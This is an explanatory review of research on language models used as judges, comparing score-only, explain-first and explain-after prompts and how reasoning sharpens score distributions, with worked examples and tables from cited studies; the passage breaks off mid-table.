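# Whether reasoning before rating improves language-model judgments of personality and style

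## How a language model rates a text, and how its ratings are checked

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by predicting what comes next. Since about 2023, researchers and companies have also used them to grade text. They ask a model how fluent a summary is, how formal an email sounds or how extraverted the author of a post seems, and record the number it gives. A model used this way is called a judge. According to *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), judges are appealing because they combine the low cost of automatic scoring with some of the attention to context of human graders.

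Many prompts tell the judge to write out its reasoning before it gives a score. This practice comes from chain-of-thought prompting, which helps models with numerical problems by having them work through the problem in writing before they answer. The assumption is that a judge that analyses a text first will give a score closer to a person's. Published results are mixed. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, advised users always to ask ChatGPT for an explanation or analysis when it rates. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that judges often did better without the reasoning. Neither team studied personality, and they differed in how they obtained a score from the model and in what they compared it with.

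### One message, three prompts

Take a short message: "Thanks so much for covering my shift on Friday. I hope your mum is feeling better!" The task is to rate its warmth from 1 to 5. A typical prompt has four parts: a description of the task, a definition of warmth with the criteria for rating it, the message, and a closing line that asks for the answer. The three formats at issue differ only in the closing line. Modelled on Chiang and Lee's wording, they might run:

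- Score-only: "Warmth (number only):"
- Reason-first: "Start with 'Analysis:' and discuss how warm the message is. Then put the number on a new line after 'Rating:'."
- Explain-after: "Start with 'Rating:' and the number. Then justify it on a new line after 'Rationale:'."

Chiang and Lee call the reason-first format analyze-rate and the explain-after format rate-explain. The order matters because a language model writes from left to right, and each new piece of text depends only on what comes before it. The score therefore depends partly on the analysis in the reason-first format, but it can't depend on an explanation that is written afterward. If the explain-after score still differs from the score-only one, the cause must be the prompt, which already includes the request for an explanation. Comparing reason-first with explain-after comes closer to isolating the effect of the written analysis,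 though the two prompts also differ slightly in wording.

Reasoning can also be free-form, where a prompt such as "think step by step" lets the judge pick its own steps, or structured, where the prompt sets them. For the message above, a structured prompt might have the judge give separate marks for whether the writer thanks the reader, whether the writer shows concern, and how friendly the phrasing is, before giving an overall score. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) describes PsyCoT, a method for detecting personality in text that takes its steps from psychological questionnaires.

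The label "chain-of-thought" does not reliably indicate which format a study used. G-Eval, an influential judging method from 2023, has a model write a list of evaluation steps and adds the list to the prompt. Its developers call this automatic chain-of-thought, but the judge is then told to output only the score, so it never writes an analysis of the text it is rating. Chiang and Lee observe that the generated steps often just paraphrase the criteria.

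Developers have trained many newer models to think at length before answering, whatever the prompt contains. With this reasoning switched on, a model reasons even when given a score-only prompt, so an experiment that sets that prompt against a reason-first one compares some reasoning with more. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, avoided this problem by running all six of their judges in non-thinking mode.

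### From probabilities to a score

Language models handle text in tokens, each usually a word, part of a word or a digit, and at each position they assign a probability to every token that could come next. At the position of the score, most of the probability normally falls on the digits of the scale. The probabilities of these digits, rescaled to add up to 1, form the score distribution. Suppose that for the message about the shift the judge puts 0.10 on a score of 3, 0.60 on 4 and 0.30 on 5. The most probable score, the mode, is 4, and the mean, which weights each score by its probability, is 4.2.

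If a second message gets 0.30 on 3, 0.60 on 4 and 0.10 on 5, its mode is also 4, but its mean is 3.8. The printed digits therefore tie, although the first message is warmer by the mean. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is marked as better. On a nine-point scale, the modes tied on 17% of the pairs, and the mean still reached 72% accuracy on those ties. Over the whole collection, without written reasoning, accuracy was 84.0% with the mode and 88.0% with the mean. Across the models and settings of their main experiments, the mean did better than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) likewise treats a printed yes-or-no verdict as a single bit that remains from the underlying probability distribution.

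Reading a rating from the distribution of token probabilities can fail in several ways. A score may take more than one token. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a judge on a 0 to 100 scale whose first token was nearly always a single digit, so a method that looked only at that token would have read 85 as 8 without raising an error. The distribution can also contain almost no information. In *Unused information in token probability distribution of generative LLM* (2024), the model put nearly 100% on one answer, and the researchers had to flatten the probabilities artificially before the mean was useful. Commercial services may also disclose probabilities for only the 20 most probable tokens, or for none.

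When the probabilities aren't available, a researcher can run the same prompt many times and average the printed scores. Chiang and Lee did this with 20 runs per text. In the reason-first format, each run contains a different analysis, so their average combines scores based on many analyses. Wang and colleagues had the judge write a single analysis and then used the probability distribution over the scores that could follow it. That distribution is usually narrower than the one a score-only prompt gives, an effect known as sharpening. This difference in procedure may partly explain why the two papers give opposite advice.

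### Measuring agreement

Three measures do most of the work in this literature, and they can disagree badly about the same judge.

Pearson correlation, written r, captures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. With x for the human scores, y for the judge's, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²].

It runs from −1 to 1. Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients are relatives that use only the order of the texts.

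Cohen's kappa measures how often two raters give the same score, corrected for chance: κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ). pₒ is the share of texts that get the same score from both raters, and pₑ is the share expected to match by chance, given how often each rater uses each score. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance. Weighted versions give partial credit when the two scores are close.

Mean absolute error is the average size of the difference between the two scores, Σ|y − x| / n for n texts. It is measured in points on the rating scale, so an error of 1 is worse on a five-point scale than on a hundred-point one.

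Suppose human raters score four messages 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale, and a language model scores them 3, 4, 5 and 6.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 |
| Mean absolute error | 1.00 point |
| Exact matches | 0 of 4 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 |
| Kappa with squared-distance weights | 0.71 |

The judge's correlation is perfect but its unweighted kappa is worse than chance, because it gets the order and spacing of the messages exactly right and every score wrong. A constant offset like this is the simplest case of a severity shift, a general rise or fall in the scores that leaves the order largely unchanged. Mean absolute error does not separate this judge from one that gave all four messages 3.5, which would also be off by 1 point on average but would not distinguish warmer messages from cooler ones. Li and colleagues prefer the intraclass correlation, which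 rewards the right order but also penalises an offset. It is 0.77 in this example.

The same split appears in real data on personality. Psychologists commonly describe personality by five broad traits, the Big Five: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (being organised and responsible), extraversion (being outgoing and energetic), agreeableness (kindness and cooperation) and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and distress). Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rate 1,214 Italian Facebook users on these traits from their posts. The study used a score-only format with a seven-point scale and compared the ratings with the users' own questionnaire answers. The models' combined ratings had a slightly higher rank correlation with self-reported conscientiousness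 (0.17) than with neuroticism (0.13), but their scores for conscientiousness were much less accurate. The mean absolute error was 2.01 points for conscientiousness, against 2.05 for random guesses, and 1.20 for neuroticism, against 1.85. The models picked up a little of who was more conscientious than whom, but they rated nearly the whole sample too low on that trait.

A claim that reasoning "improves agreement" therefore means little unless the measure and the rating scale are specified. Li and colleagues had people and models score the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Absolute agreement between people and models was highest on the 0 to 5 scale and lowest on the 0 to 10 scale.

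### What the judge is compared with

For personality, the most common form of human judgment used as a reference is self-report. The writer of the text fills in a questionnaire, and the researcher checks whether the judge's score predicts the result. These questionnaires can be very short. Marengo and colleagues used one with two items per trait, and the interview study by Zhu and colleagues also used ten items in all.

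The judge's ratings can also be compared with those of people who read the same text. In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (2025), three annotators rated each text from −2 to +2 on how strongly it expressed a trait. The trait expressed in a text can differ from the writer's own personality. For example, a brusque person can write a warm thank-you note. If the judge rates the note high on warmth, that rating is correct for the note, and readers will probably agree with it, even though it will not match the writer's questionnaire score.

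*Affective and interpersonal expression in young adults during simulated interviews* explains that self-reports and observers' ratings generally differ because a self-report covers how a person typically behaves across situations, whereas observers see a brief sample from one. Even in the study's job-interview setting, where the two matched most clearly, self-reported and observer-rated extraversion correlated at only 0.41, and four of the six traits measured showed no reliable link.

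In *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025), 49 annotators and ChatGPT judged writers' traits from a limited number of their statements. ChatGPT's average agreement with the annotators was 0.45, slightly above the 0.43 among the annotators themselves. Its judgments matched the writers' own test scores 55% of the time. ChatGPT therefore judged much like an ordinary reader, but was much less good at detecting how the writers saw themselves. The comparison with ordinary readers deserves some caution because the annotators barely agreed with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.18 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

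The third reference is readers' choice of the better of two texts. The judge scores a point if it favours the same one. Wang and colleagues used this kind of data in their main experiments, which included RewardBench and MT-Bench, and gave half a point for a predicted tie. For MT-Bench, they measured accuracy only on the 1,132 of 1,814 pairs where the human verdicts were unanimous, which leaves out the cases people found hard. Preferences also don't reveal shifts in severity, because a judge that marks both texts a point too high still picks the same winner. A reader may also prefer the cooler of two messages because it suits the occasion, so success at predicting preferences is only indirect evidence that a judge can rate warmth.

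Agreement between two models is no substitute for any of these. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) found moderate to strong correlations between two judges' trait scores, but did not treat the scores as measurements of what human readers would perceive.

### Why no judge reaches a correlation of 1

Human references contain noise. People answer a questionnaire differently on another day, and two readers give the same message a 3 and a 4. Psychologists express the steadiness of a measure as its reliability, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for none, and noise pulls correlations towards zero by a known amount. *A standard for test reliability in group research* credits the formula to the psychologist Charles Spearman:

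observed r = true r × √(reliability of the judge × reliability of the reference).

In the Facebook study, the self-report scale for openness had a reliability of 0.42. Even a judge that gave identical scores on every run and tracked the real trait perfectly (so that its reliability and the true r were both 1) would correlate with that scale at only √0.42, or about 0.65, whatever the prompt. Marengo and colleagues observed a correlation of 0.20. Dividing by 0.65 gives their corrected figure of 0.31, which is still modest, so noise in the questionnaire explains only part of the gap. The correction is rough because it assumes that the errors of judge and reference are independent, and because the reliability estimate they used tends to come out low for two-item scales.

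Because of this ceiling, some researchers compare model judges with human ones. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) found that its models' correlations with self-report were as high as or higher than its benchmarks, which included the usual agreement between a person's self-description and someone else's description of them.

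The formula also applies to tests of whether reasoning helps. Against a reference with a reliability of 0.42, a prompt that raised the true correlation from 0.50 to 0.60 would raise the observed one only from 0.32 to 0.39, a difference that is easy to miss in a small sample. The observed correlation also depends on the judge's own reliability. In the Facebook study, a single GPT-4o rating of conscientiousness had a reliability of 0.70, and the average of ten had 0.96, which raises the judge's factor in the formula from 0.84 to 0.98. An experimenter who compared the average of ten reason-first runs with one score-only run would therefore see a higher correlation even if the reasoning had contributed nothing.

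## Explaining before the score, after it, or not at all

Chiang and Lee averaged 20 runs in every format of their main experiment, so unequal averaging can't explain their results. Their judge was the June 2023 version of ChatGPT, a GPT-3.5 model that newer models have long surpassed, so the sizes of the effects may not hold today. Their design is still useful because they varied both whether the judge gave an explanation and whether it came before or after the score.

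Chiang and Lee used two collections of texts that people had already rated. SummEval contains 1,600 summaries of news articles, 16 for each of 100 articles. Five people scored each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Topical-Chat contains 360 replies to 60 conversations, with human scores for naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness (whether the reply uses a fact supplied with the conversation). Chiang and Lee tested score-only, explain-after and reason-first formats, plus one they call free text, in which the prompt ends with a question such as "How coherent is the summary?" and the judge can answer in any form. The table gives the Pearson correlation between the judge's average score and the average human score.

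| Quality | Score-only | Free text | Explain-after | Reason-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval: coherence | 0.344 | 0.460 | 0.557 | 0.635 |
| SummEval: consistency | 0.328 | 0.476 | 0.473 | 0.537 |
| SummEval: fluency | 0.361 | 0.477 | 0.451 | 0.479 |
| SummEval: relevance | 0.353 | 0.324 | 0.509 | 0.444 |
| Topical-Chat: naturalness | 0.408 | 0.464 | 0.524 | 0.573 |
| Topical-Chat: coherence | 0.443 | 0.524 | 0.477 | 0.486 |
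| Topical-Chat: engagingness | 0.557 | 0.611 | 0.567 | 0.628 |
| Topical-Chat: groundedness | 0.358 | 0.563 | 0.580 | 0.725 |

Both formats with an explanation did better than score-only on all eight qualities, though on engagingness explain-after was ahead by only 0.01.

The reason-first figures for Topical-Chat are probably unreliable. Chiang and Lee also calculated the correlations a second way, separately for the replies to each conversation and then averaged. Every other row changes between the two calculations, with score-only groundedness rising from 0.358 to 0.666. The reason-first row is identical to three decimal places on all four qualities, so someone almost certainly copied it from one table to the other. In the second calculation, explain-after has higher correlations than reason-first on naturalness (0.621 against 0.573) and groundedness (0.771 against 0.725), and slightly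 lower ones on the other two qualities. The comparison between explaining first and explaining afterward therefore depends on SummEval.

On SummEval, the average over the four qualities was 0.35 for score-only, 0.43 for free text, 0.50 for explain-after and 0.52 for reason-first. Explain-after therefore achieved about 85% of reason-first's gain over score-only, even though its explanation came too late to affect the score. Chiang and Lee did not find either order significantly better, and suggested that users could average scores from both.

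Even the small lead of reason-first depended on temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's output varies from run to run. The figures above come from a temperature of 1. At 0.7 the two orders tied at an average of 0.47. At 0.3 explain-after was ahead, 0.49 to 0.45, mainly because the reason-first correlation for relevance had dropped to 0.319. Reason-first plausibly does better at a high temperature because the 20 runs contain rather different analyses, and averaging over them helps in a way that any single analysis doesn't. The lower-temperature tests used only five runs per text, which makes the comparison a little less clear, although Chiang and Lee report that using more than five made little difference.

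### Evaluation steps in the prompt

Yang Liu and colleagues reported in *G-Eval* (2023) a Spearman correlation of 0.514 between GPT-4's scores under their method and human ratings of summaries. The evaluation steps in *G-Eval* are part of the prompt, so this correlation is not evidence that reasoning before rating helps. For coherence, the steps are essentially to read the article, compare the summary with it and assign a score.

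Chiang and Lee noticed that adding the steps often changed the correlation by less than 0.02 in the GPT-4 results. With ChatGPT as a score-only judge, the steps raised the Pearson correlation for coherence from 0.344 to 0.450, with smaller gains for consistency and relevance, but lowered the correlation for fluency from 0.361 to 0.319. On Topical-Chat, they did not significantly change the correlation for three qualities and reduced it for groundedness. Combining the steps with explain-after gave similar results. On Topical-Chat, the correlation rose slightly for three qualities and fell slightly for groundedness.

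G-Eval's published prompt for fluency used a scale of 1 to 3 and criteria that differed from those the human raters had followed on their scale of 1 to 5. In the reason-first format, this mismatch significantly reduced the correlation with human ratings. Chiang and Lee attribute this to ChatGPT keeping closer to the written criteria when it has to analyse the text first. If so, the usefulness of a written analysis depends on the definition in the prompt, which matters for a word like "warmth" that two prompts could easily define differently.

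### How a later explanation could improve an earlier score

Since the explanation itself can't account for the success of explain-after, Chiang and Lee suggest that ChatGPT tends to give scores that are easy to justify when the prompt already asks for a justification, and that a score close to the human one is easier to justify than a strange one. They did not test this conjecture. It is plausible because, in ordinary writing, a mark that comes with a justification is often one that somebody thought about, and a model trained on such writing could assign different probabilities to the digits when the prompt asks for a justification.

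A simpler reading is that the prompt's wording, rather than the explanation itself, affects the score. The score-only prompt ends with "Evaluation Form (scores ONLY)" and the name of the quality being rated. The explain-after prompt drops that restriction, tells the model to start with the word "Rating:" and asks for a rationale. Any of these changes could shift the score.

The free-text results favour the view that the prompt's wording mattered most. Chiang and Lee first assumed that free text did well because ChatGPT was explaining itself, but then found that most of its replies were a bare number. Although the prompt didn't ask for an explanation, free text still achieved about half of reason-first's improvement over score-only on SummEval. Its questions also restate the criteria in simpler words. For coherence, the question is how well the sentences fit together. The relevance question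 combines whether the summary is relevant with whether it contains only the important information, and relevance is the only quality on which free text did worse than score-only. That could be a coincidence, but one would expect it if the wording mattered most.

An experiment could separate the two readings by keeping the score first but replacing the explanation with an unrelated task, such as translating the first sentence. If the gain remained, the prospect of having to justify the score couldn't be the cause.

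Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel (2024), in *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?*, tested the effect of asking for an explanation while changing almost nothing else. They had ChatGPT and three small open models rate 1,056 short stories from 1 to 5 on relevance, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity. Their plain prompt ends with "Rating:" and doesn't forbid an explanation. Their second prompt adds "and explain your answer" but also ends with "Rating:", so the number still comes before the explanation.

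The added words barely changed the four models' Kendall correlations with human ratings of individual stories, and no model's average rating moved by more than 0.10 points. Chhun and colleagues also ranked the systems that had written the stories by their average scores and compared this ranking with the human one. The average Kendall correlation between the rankings rose from 0.70 to 0.78 for Beluga-13B and fell slightly for the other three models, including from 0.46 to 0.42 for ChatGPT.

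If expecting to explain made a judge more careful, those four words should have helped. The two studies are consistent if the "scores ONLY" restriction caused the trouble in Chiang and Lee's experiment, since Chhun and colleagues' plain prompt doesn't contain it. I would not call that settled, because asking for an explanation only tests the effect of explaining if the model gives one. With a longer prompt that also gave scoring guidelines, 40% of Beluga-13B's ratings came without any explanation. Human raters who checked 100 of its explanations found unsubstantiated claims, with no explicit reference to the story, at a rate of 31%.

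### When the analysis comes first

When text comes before the score, the model can use it to choose the score. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), models rated the plausibility of answers to commonsense questions with and without first seeing a rationale. Rationales in favour of an answer raised a large share of the ratings, and rationales against it lowered them sharply. Human ratings shifted too. An analysis can therefore move a score towards the conclusion it supports, but agreement with people improves only if that conclusion is closer to their view than the model's initial judgment was.

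In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) assembled JUDGE-BENCH, a set of 20 datasets with over 70,000 items that people had judged, and tested 11 models on it. Their standard prompt told the judge not to explain its answer. For nine of the models, they also tested a prompt that told the judge to think step by step before answering. They describe the effect of reasoning as inconsistent.

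The table shows Spearman correlations for three of the nine models and omits translation and the grading of logical arguments. In each cell, the first number is for score-only and the second is for reason-first.

| Texts and qualities | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topical-Chat replies | 0.26 → 0.22 | 0.28 → 0.14 | 0.21 → 0.06 |
| Persona Chat replies | 0.22 → 0.20 | −0.02 → 0.09 | 0.02 → 0.06 |
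| Plausibility of replies, written dialogue | 0.69 → 0.69 | 0.60 → 0.62 | 0.63 → 0.25 |
| Plausibility of replies, phone calls | 0.66 → 0.60 | 0.45 → 0.48 | 0.56 → 0.07 |
| Quality of recipes | 0.78 → 0.67 | 0.66 → 0.64 | 0.57 → 0.42 |
| SummEval summaries | 0.35 → 0.45 | 0.44 → 0.48 | 0.48 → 0.35 |
| NewsRoom summaries | 0.59 → 0.57 | 0.59 → 0.53 | 0.50 → 0.46 |

Reasoning improved results in 6 of these 21 comparisons and worsened them in 14. Most of the changes for GPT-4o and Llama were small. Mixtral, an older open model, lost nearly all of its agreement with people on whether a reply could belong to a phone call.

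Elsewhere, on two yes-or-no properties of the Persona Chat replies, GPT-4o's average kappa rose from 0.24 to 0.83, while Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 0.24 to 0.13. A user therefore could not have predicted the gain from the task alone.

Both studies use SummEval and Topical-Chat, which makes the disagreement with Chiang and Lee easier to examine. Bavaresco and colleagues took one reply per text, without random sampling, so each reason-first score depended on a single analysis, whereas Chiang and Lee averaged over 20. The reason-first prompt in JUDGE-BENCH also required a final sentence declaring one of the labels "correct", which suits a question with a right answer better than a rating of how engaging a reply is. The human ratings of Topical-Chat are also very noisy, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.08, so a drop from 0.26 to 0.22 means little by itself.

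GPT-4o's gain on SummEval may not be due to better judgment either. Bavaresco and colleagues replaced unusable replies with random scores, and about 13% of GPT-4o's replies on SummEval were unusable. The commercial models were limited to five tokens in the standard format but could use 1,000 with reasoning. Producing more usable replies would have raised the correlation even if the model's judgment had not improved.

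### Consistency without a human reference

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) introduced SAGE, a test of whether judges contradict themselves, which leaves human ratings out of its main measurements. It has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares every pair of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time. The main measure, instability, is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts don't match. A second measure is the number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking. The six answers come from models of very different ability in the easy version and from a single model in the hard version.

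The standard SAGE prompt asks for an explanation and then a verdict. Feng and colleagues reran their 13 models with a prompt that allowed only the verdict. On the easy version, instability rose for 10 of the 13. On the hard version, it rose for 7 and fell for 6. Qwen3-30B's instability rose from 0.413 to 0.649, while DeepSeek-V3's fell from 0.467 to 0.349.

The results only loosely fit Feng and colleagues' description of this as a difference between weaker models, which need the explanation, and top models, which don't. GPT-4o-mini was the second least stable model on the hard version when it explained itself, and it improved from 0.502 to 0.417 when it didn't. The small Qwen3-4B and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed, though Gemini is trained to think before answering and may have reasoned under both prompts.

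Writing down the criteria helped more reliably. When the judge wrote a rubric once for each question and applied it to every pair of answers, instability fell by 16.1%. Feng and colleagues conclude that without a fixed rubric, judges change their standards from one pair to the next.

A judge can be consistent without agreeing with humans. One that called every pair a tie would get a perfect result on both SAGE measures, and so would one that always chose the longer answer. Feng and colleagues argue that consistency can still serve as a proxy for accuracy, because a judge that contradicts itself must be wrong somewhere. If the answers have a correct ranking, contradictions do imply a minimum number of errors, but a judge with no contradictions can still be wrong throughout. The researchers also found that, across the 13 models, those with more contradictions made more errors against the RewardBench2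 reference labels (Spearman correlation 0.879). But a more capable model is likely to be both more consistent and more accurate, so this doesn't show that a prompt that makes one model more consistent also brings its verdicts closer to people's.

Beluga-13B's story ratings were consistent across runs but agreed only weakly with human ratings. Over three runs with the plain prompt, its scores had intraclass correlations between 0.80 and 0.93, depending on the criterion, compared with 0.28 to 0.56 among the human raters. Its Kendall correlation with the average human rating of the same stories was about 0.25.

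## How written reasoning narrows and shifts the scores

Suppose a judge with a score-only prompt rates two messages for warmth from 1 to 5. For message A, it assigns a probability of 0.35 to a score of 3, 0.55 to 4 and 0.10 to 5. For message B, it assigns 0.15 to 3, 0.55 to 4 and 0.30 to 5. Both messages have a modal score of 4, but the mean is 3.75 for A and 4.15 for B.

If the judge writes an analysis of A before rating it, it might mention the thanks and the kind closing line, add that the message is rather short, and conclude that the writer is quite warm. After "quite warm", almost no rating but 4 fits. The analysis of B may well end in the same words. If each analysis leaves 98% of the probability on 4 and splits the other 2% evenly between 3 and 5, both means are 4.00. Even if A's other 2% all fell on 3 and B's all fell on 5, the means would differ by only 0.04, compared with 0.40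 before. This sharpening removes differences that only the mean could show.

The probabilities should narrow when the analysis finds decisive evidence, such as plainly sarcastic thanks. This sharpening does harm when it happens only because the judge had to write down some conclusion and would have written a different one on another run.

### Spread within one analysis and between several

Researchers often call a single written-out piece of reasoning a trace. Let x be the prompt, including the text to be rated, t a trace and s a score. Then

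p(s | x) = Σₜ p(t | x) × p(s | x, t).

The overall probability of a score, p(s | x), is the average of its probability after each trace t the judge could write, weighted by the probability of that trace. A single run of a reason-first prompt produces only one trace, so the score distribution at the end of that run is p(s | x, t), not p(s | x).

The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, splits in a matching way:

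Var(s | x) = Eₜ[Var(s | x, t)] + Varₜ(E[s | x, t]).

E stands for an average. Eₜ[Var(s | x, t)] is the average spread of scores within a trace, and Varₜ(E[s | x, t]) is how much the average score varies between traces.

For message A, the score-only distribution has a variance of about 0.39. Suppose that 35% of the judge's traces lead almost certainly to a 3, 55% to a 4 and 10% to a 5. Hardly any variance remains within each trace, but the variance between traces is still about 0.39, and sampling enough traces can recover it. If every trace instead leads to a 4, the scores don't vary between traces either, and further sampling can't recover the original variance.

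Both equations describe only the reason-first prompt. A score-only prompt produces its own distribution, which need not match the average over traces. Experiments are needed to tell whether the two match for a given judge.

### Reading the mean, with and without reasoning

Wang and colleagues compared reason-first with score-only prompts on RewardBench and MT-Bench. They tested four judges, including GPT-4o, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B and Prometheus-2, a small model trained for judging, and used both the mode and the mean of each judge's scores. When they used the mean, reasoning lowered accuracy in 30 of 40 comparisons. They attribute this to sharpening, and their measurements of spread support that explanation. Reasoning reduced the spread of GPT-4o's scores by about 60%, from 0.103 to 0.039.

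When Llama-3.1-8B rated without reasoning first, its accuracy rose from 72.7% to 79.3% by the mean and from 69.6% to 72.2% by the mode. The mean's lead over the mode therefore grew from 3.1 points to 7.1. We would expect this if reasoning sharpens the score distribution, because the mean and the mode are nearly the same when one digit has almost all the probability. Sharpening doesn't as easily explain why the mode also improved. Perhaps the small model's analyses sometimes led it to a worse score, or made it give both texts the same score more often.

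The pattern did not hold when the judge saw both texts together and had to choose the better one, a task for which small judges often needed the reasoning. Without it, Prometheus-2's accuracy fell from 75.4% to 33.4%. Random guessing would get about half the pairs right, so this looks more like a failure to handle the prompt than poor judgment. Prometheus models are trained to write feedback before giving a result. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, also found that a Prometheus model did not follow prompts that asked for only a rating or only a yes or no.

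Sharpening also does less harm when the model chooses directly between two messages, because a firm "B" still ranks them, whereas separate scores can tie at 4. Writing the comparison down may also help a small model compare two long texts, though this explanation is a guess.

Other work also supports the mean over the printed score but doesn't settle the question about reasoning. Girrbach and colleagues had 12 judges rate pairs of chatbot responses, one response at a time. On a five-point scale, one Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave the response that GPT-4 preferred a higher score in 50.1% of pairs and the same score in 42.5%. A ten-point scale reduced the ties to 27.1%. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, matched or beat the printed ten-point scores for most judges and raised average accuracy by up to 5 percentage points. The exceptions included Qwen3-14B,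 whose probabilities were a poor guide to quality. The printed scores came from variants of the Prometheus template, which normally asks for feedback before the score, so this comparison may combine the benefit of the mean with the effect of leaving out the reasoning. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also found that scores calculated from the whole distribution usually did better than the single decoded score.

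### A judge trained to keep its spread

Sharpening depends partly on how a judge was trained. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, point out that standard training treats all wrong scores alike. If the right score is 1, it penalizes probability on 5 no more than probability on 2. They added a penalty for the squared difference between the right score and the mean of the score distribution that follows the trace. The mean suits this penalty because it is the single number with the smallest expected squared error.

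They trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, in several ways on about 100,000 examples and tested it on four collections of rated responses. The table gives the average Pearson correlation with the reference scores.

| Training and reading of the score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, printed score | 0.488 | 0.557 |
| Training on squared error, mean score | 0.623 | 0.650 |

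Reasoning improved the correlation in both rows, although by less when the mean was available (0.027 against 0.069). Changing the training and reading the mean improved it more than reasoning did. The result is still a counterexample to the idea that reasoning must make the mean worse. Reasoning probably didn't do so here because the squared-error penalty rewards a judge for leaving some probability on neighbouring scores when its analysis could be wrong.

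The gain from reasoning also depended on whose analyses the judge learned from. In TRACT's first stage, the model learns from analyses written by GPT-4. In the second, a fresh copy of the original model learns from analyses written by the first-stage judge, paired with the original scores. When the judge learned only from GPT-4's analyses, the correlation was 0.556, well below the 0.623 that the judge trained on squared error reached without reasoning. On the training examples, the first-stage judge's typical error (root mean square) was 0.12 points when it scored after GPT-4's analysis and 0.63 when it scored the same texts after its own, so the analysis alone made the difference.

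GPT-4 supplied the reference scores for at least three of the four collections, so the table shows agreement with another model more than with people.

### Can averaging several traces bring the spread back?

Averaging the scores from several traces can in principle recover the difference between two messages, if the uncertainty has moved from within the traces to between them. Suppose the judge's traces for messages A and B lead to scores of 3, 4 and 5 in the same proportions as the original probabilities. With one trace per message, B scores higher 46% of the time, the two tie 39% of the time, and A scores higher 15% of the time. With 20 traces per message, B has the higher average roughly 97% of the time. A score-only judge with those probabilities would rank B higher on every run, after writing a single digit for each message.

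How the runs are combined matters too. Twenty typical traces for A would give seven 3s, eleven 4s and two 5s, and twenty for B would give three 3s, eleven 4s and six 5s. A majority vote returns 4 for both messages and again discards the difference, while averaging preserves it, giving 3.75 and 4.15. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, raise the same objection to majority voting in pairwise comparisons, where it treats a narrow split the same as a strong consensus. Their method uses the whole pattern of votes, including the number of ties.

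Several studies suggest that real judges vary from trace to trace. Dadkhahi and colleagues describe single samples from judges with built-in reasoning as noisy. *Rethinking LLM Judges* reports that unconstrained reasoning often made grading of competition mathematics less consistent without significantly changing performance. When Girrbach and colleagues drew ten ratings for each response, the most consistent judges matched their own most frequent score only 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent 40% to 50%.

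Variation between traces helps only if the average score over many traces differs between texts that people rate differently. If traces vary for reasons unrelated to the text, such as which detail the judge happens to mention first, averaging reduces noise but doesn't reveal a finer distinction between A and B.

Chiang and colleagues come closest to testing this. They sampled different numbers of traces from three trained judges, averaged the scores and repeated the procedure with four random seeds. The correlation rose with more traces for the judge with standard training and for Prometheus-2. It stayed flat for TRACT, whose score from one trace was already better than the standard judge's average over several. TRACT's distribution after a single trace may already contain much of the information that the other judges' scores provide only over repeated runs.

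So averaging over traces can improve an ordinary reason-first judge. It may do so by restoring the spread lost to sharpening, but this is still an inference, because Chiang and colleagues measured correlation and did not compare the spread of the averaged scores with that of a score-only prompt. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test averaging or otherwise combining many reasoning runs. A direct test would take one untuned judge, average its scores over 1, 5 and 20 traces, and compare each average with the score-only mean for the same texts. If the reason-first average came to perform as well as the score-only mean, sharpening would account for most of the loss that Wang and colleagues found. That result would also help explain why Chiang and Lee, who averaged 20 samples per text, favoured explanations.

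### When every score moves

Reasoning can also move a judge's scores up or down overall. Sharpening a lopsided distribution is enough to do this. A text with probabilities of 0.10 on a score of 3, 0.30 on 4 and 0.60 on 5 has a mean score of 4.5. If the reasoning moves nearly all the probability onto 5, the mean rises by almost half a point, although the most probable score hasn't changed. Judges often give scores near the top of the scale, so sharpening could make a judge look more lenient across a whole collection of texts.

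The content of the analysis can cause a larger shift. In *LLM as a Scorer*, Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024) asked four GPT models to rate 25 sets of machine-written dialogues, each with at least one problem such as repetition or contradiction. The scale ran from 1 for no issues to 10 for severe problems. The table gives the average scores of three of the models when the prompt specified the output format.

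| Model | Score-only | Explain-after | Reason-first |
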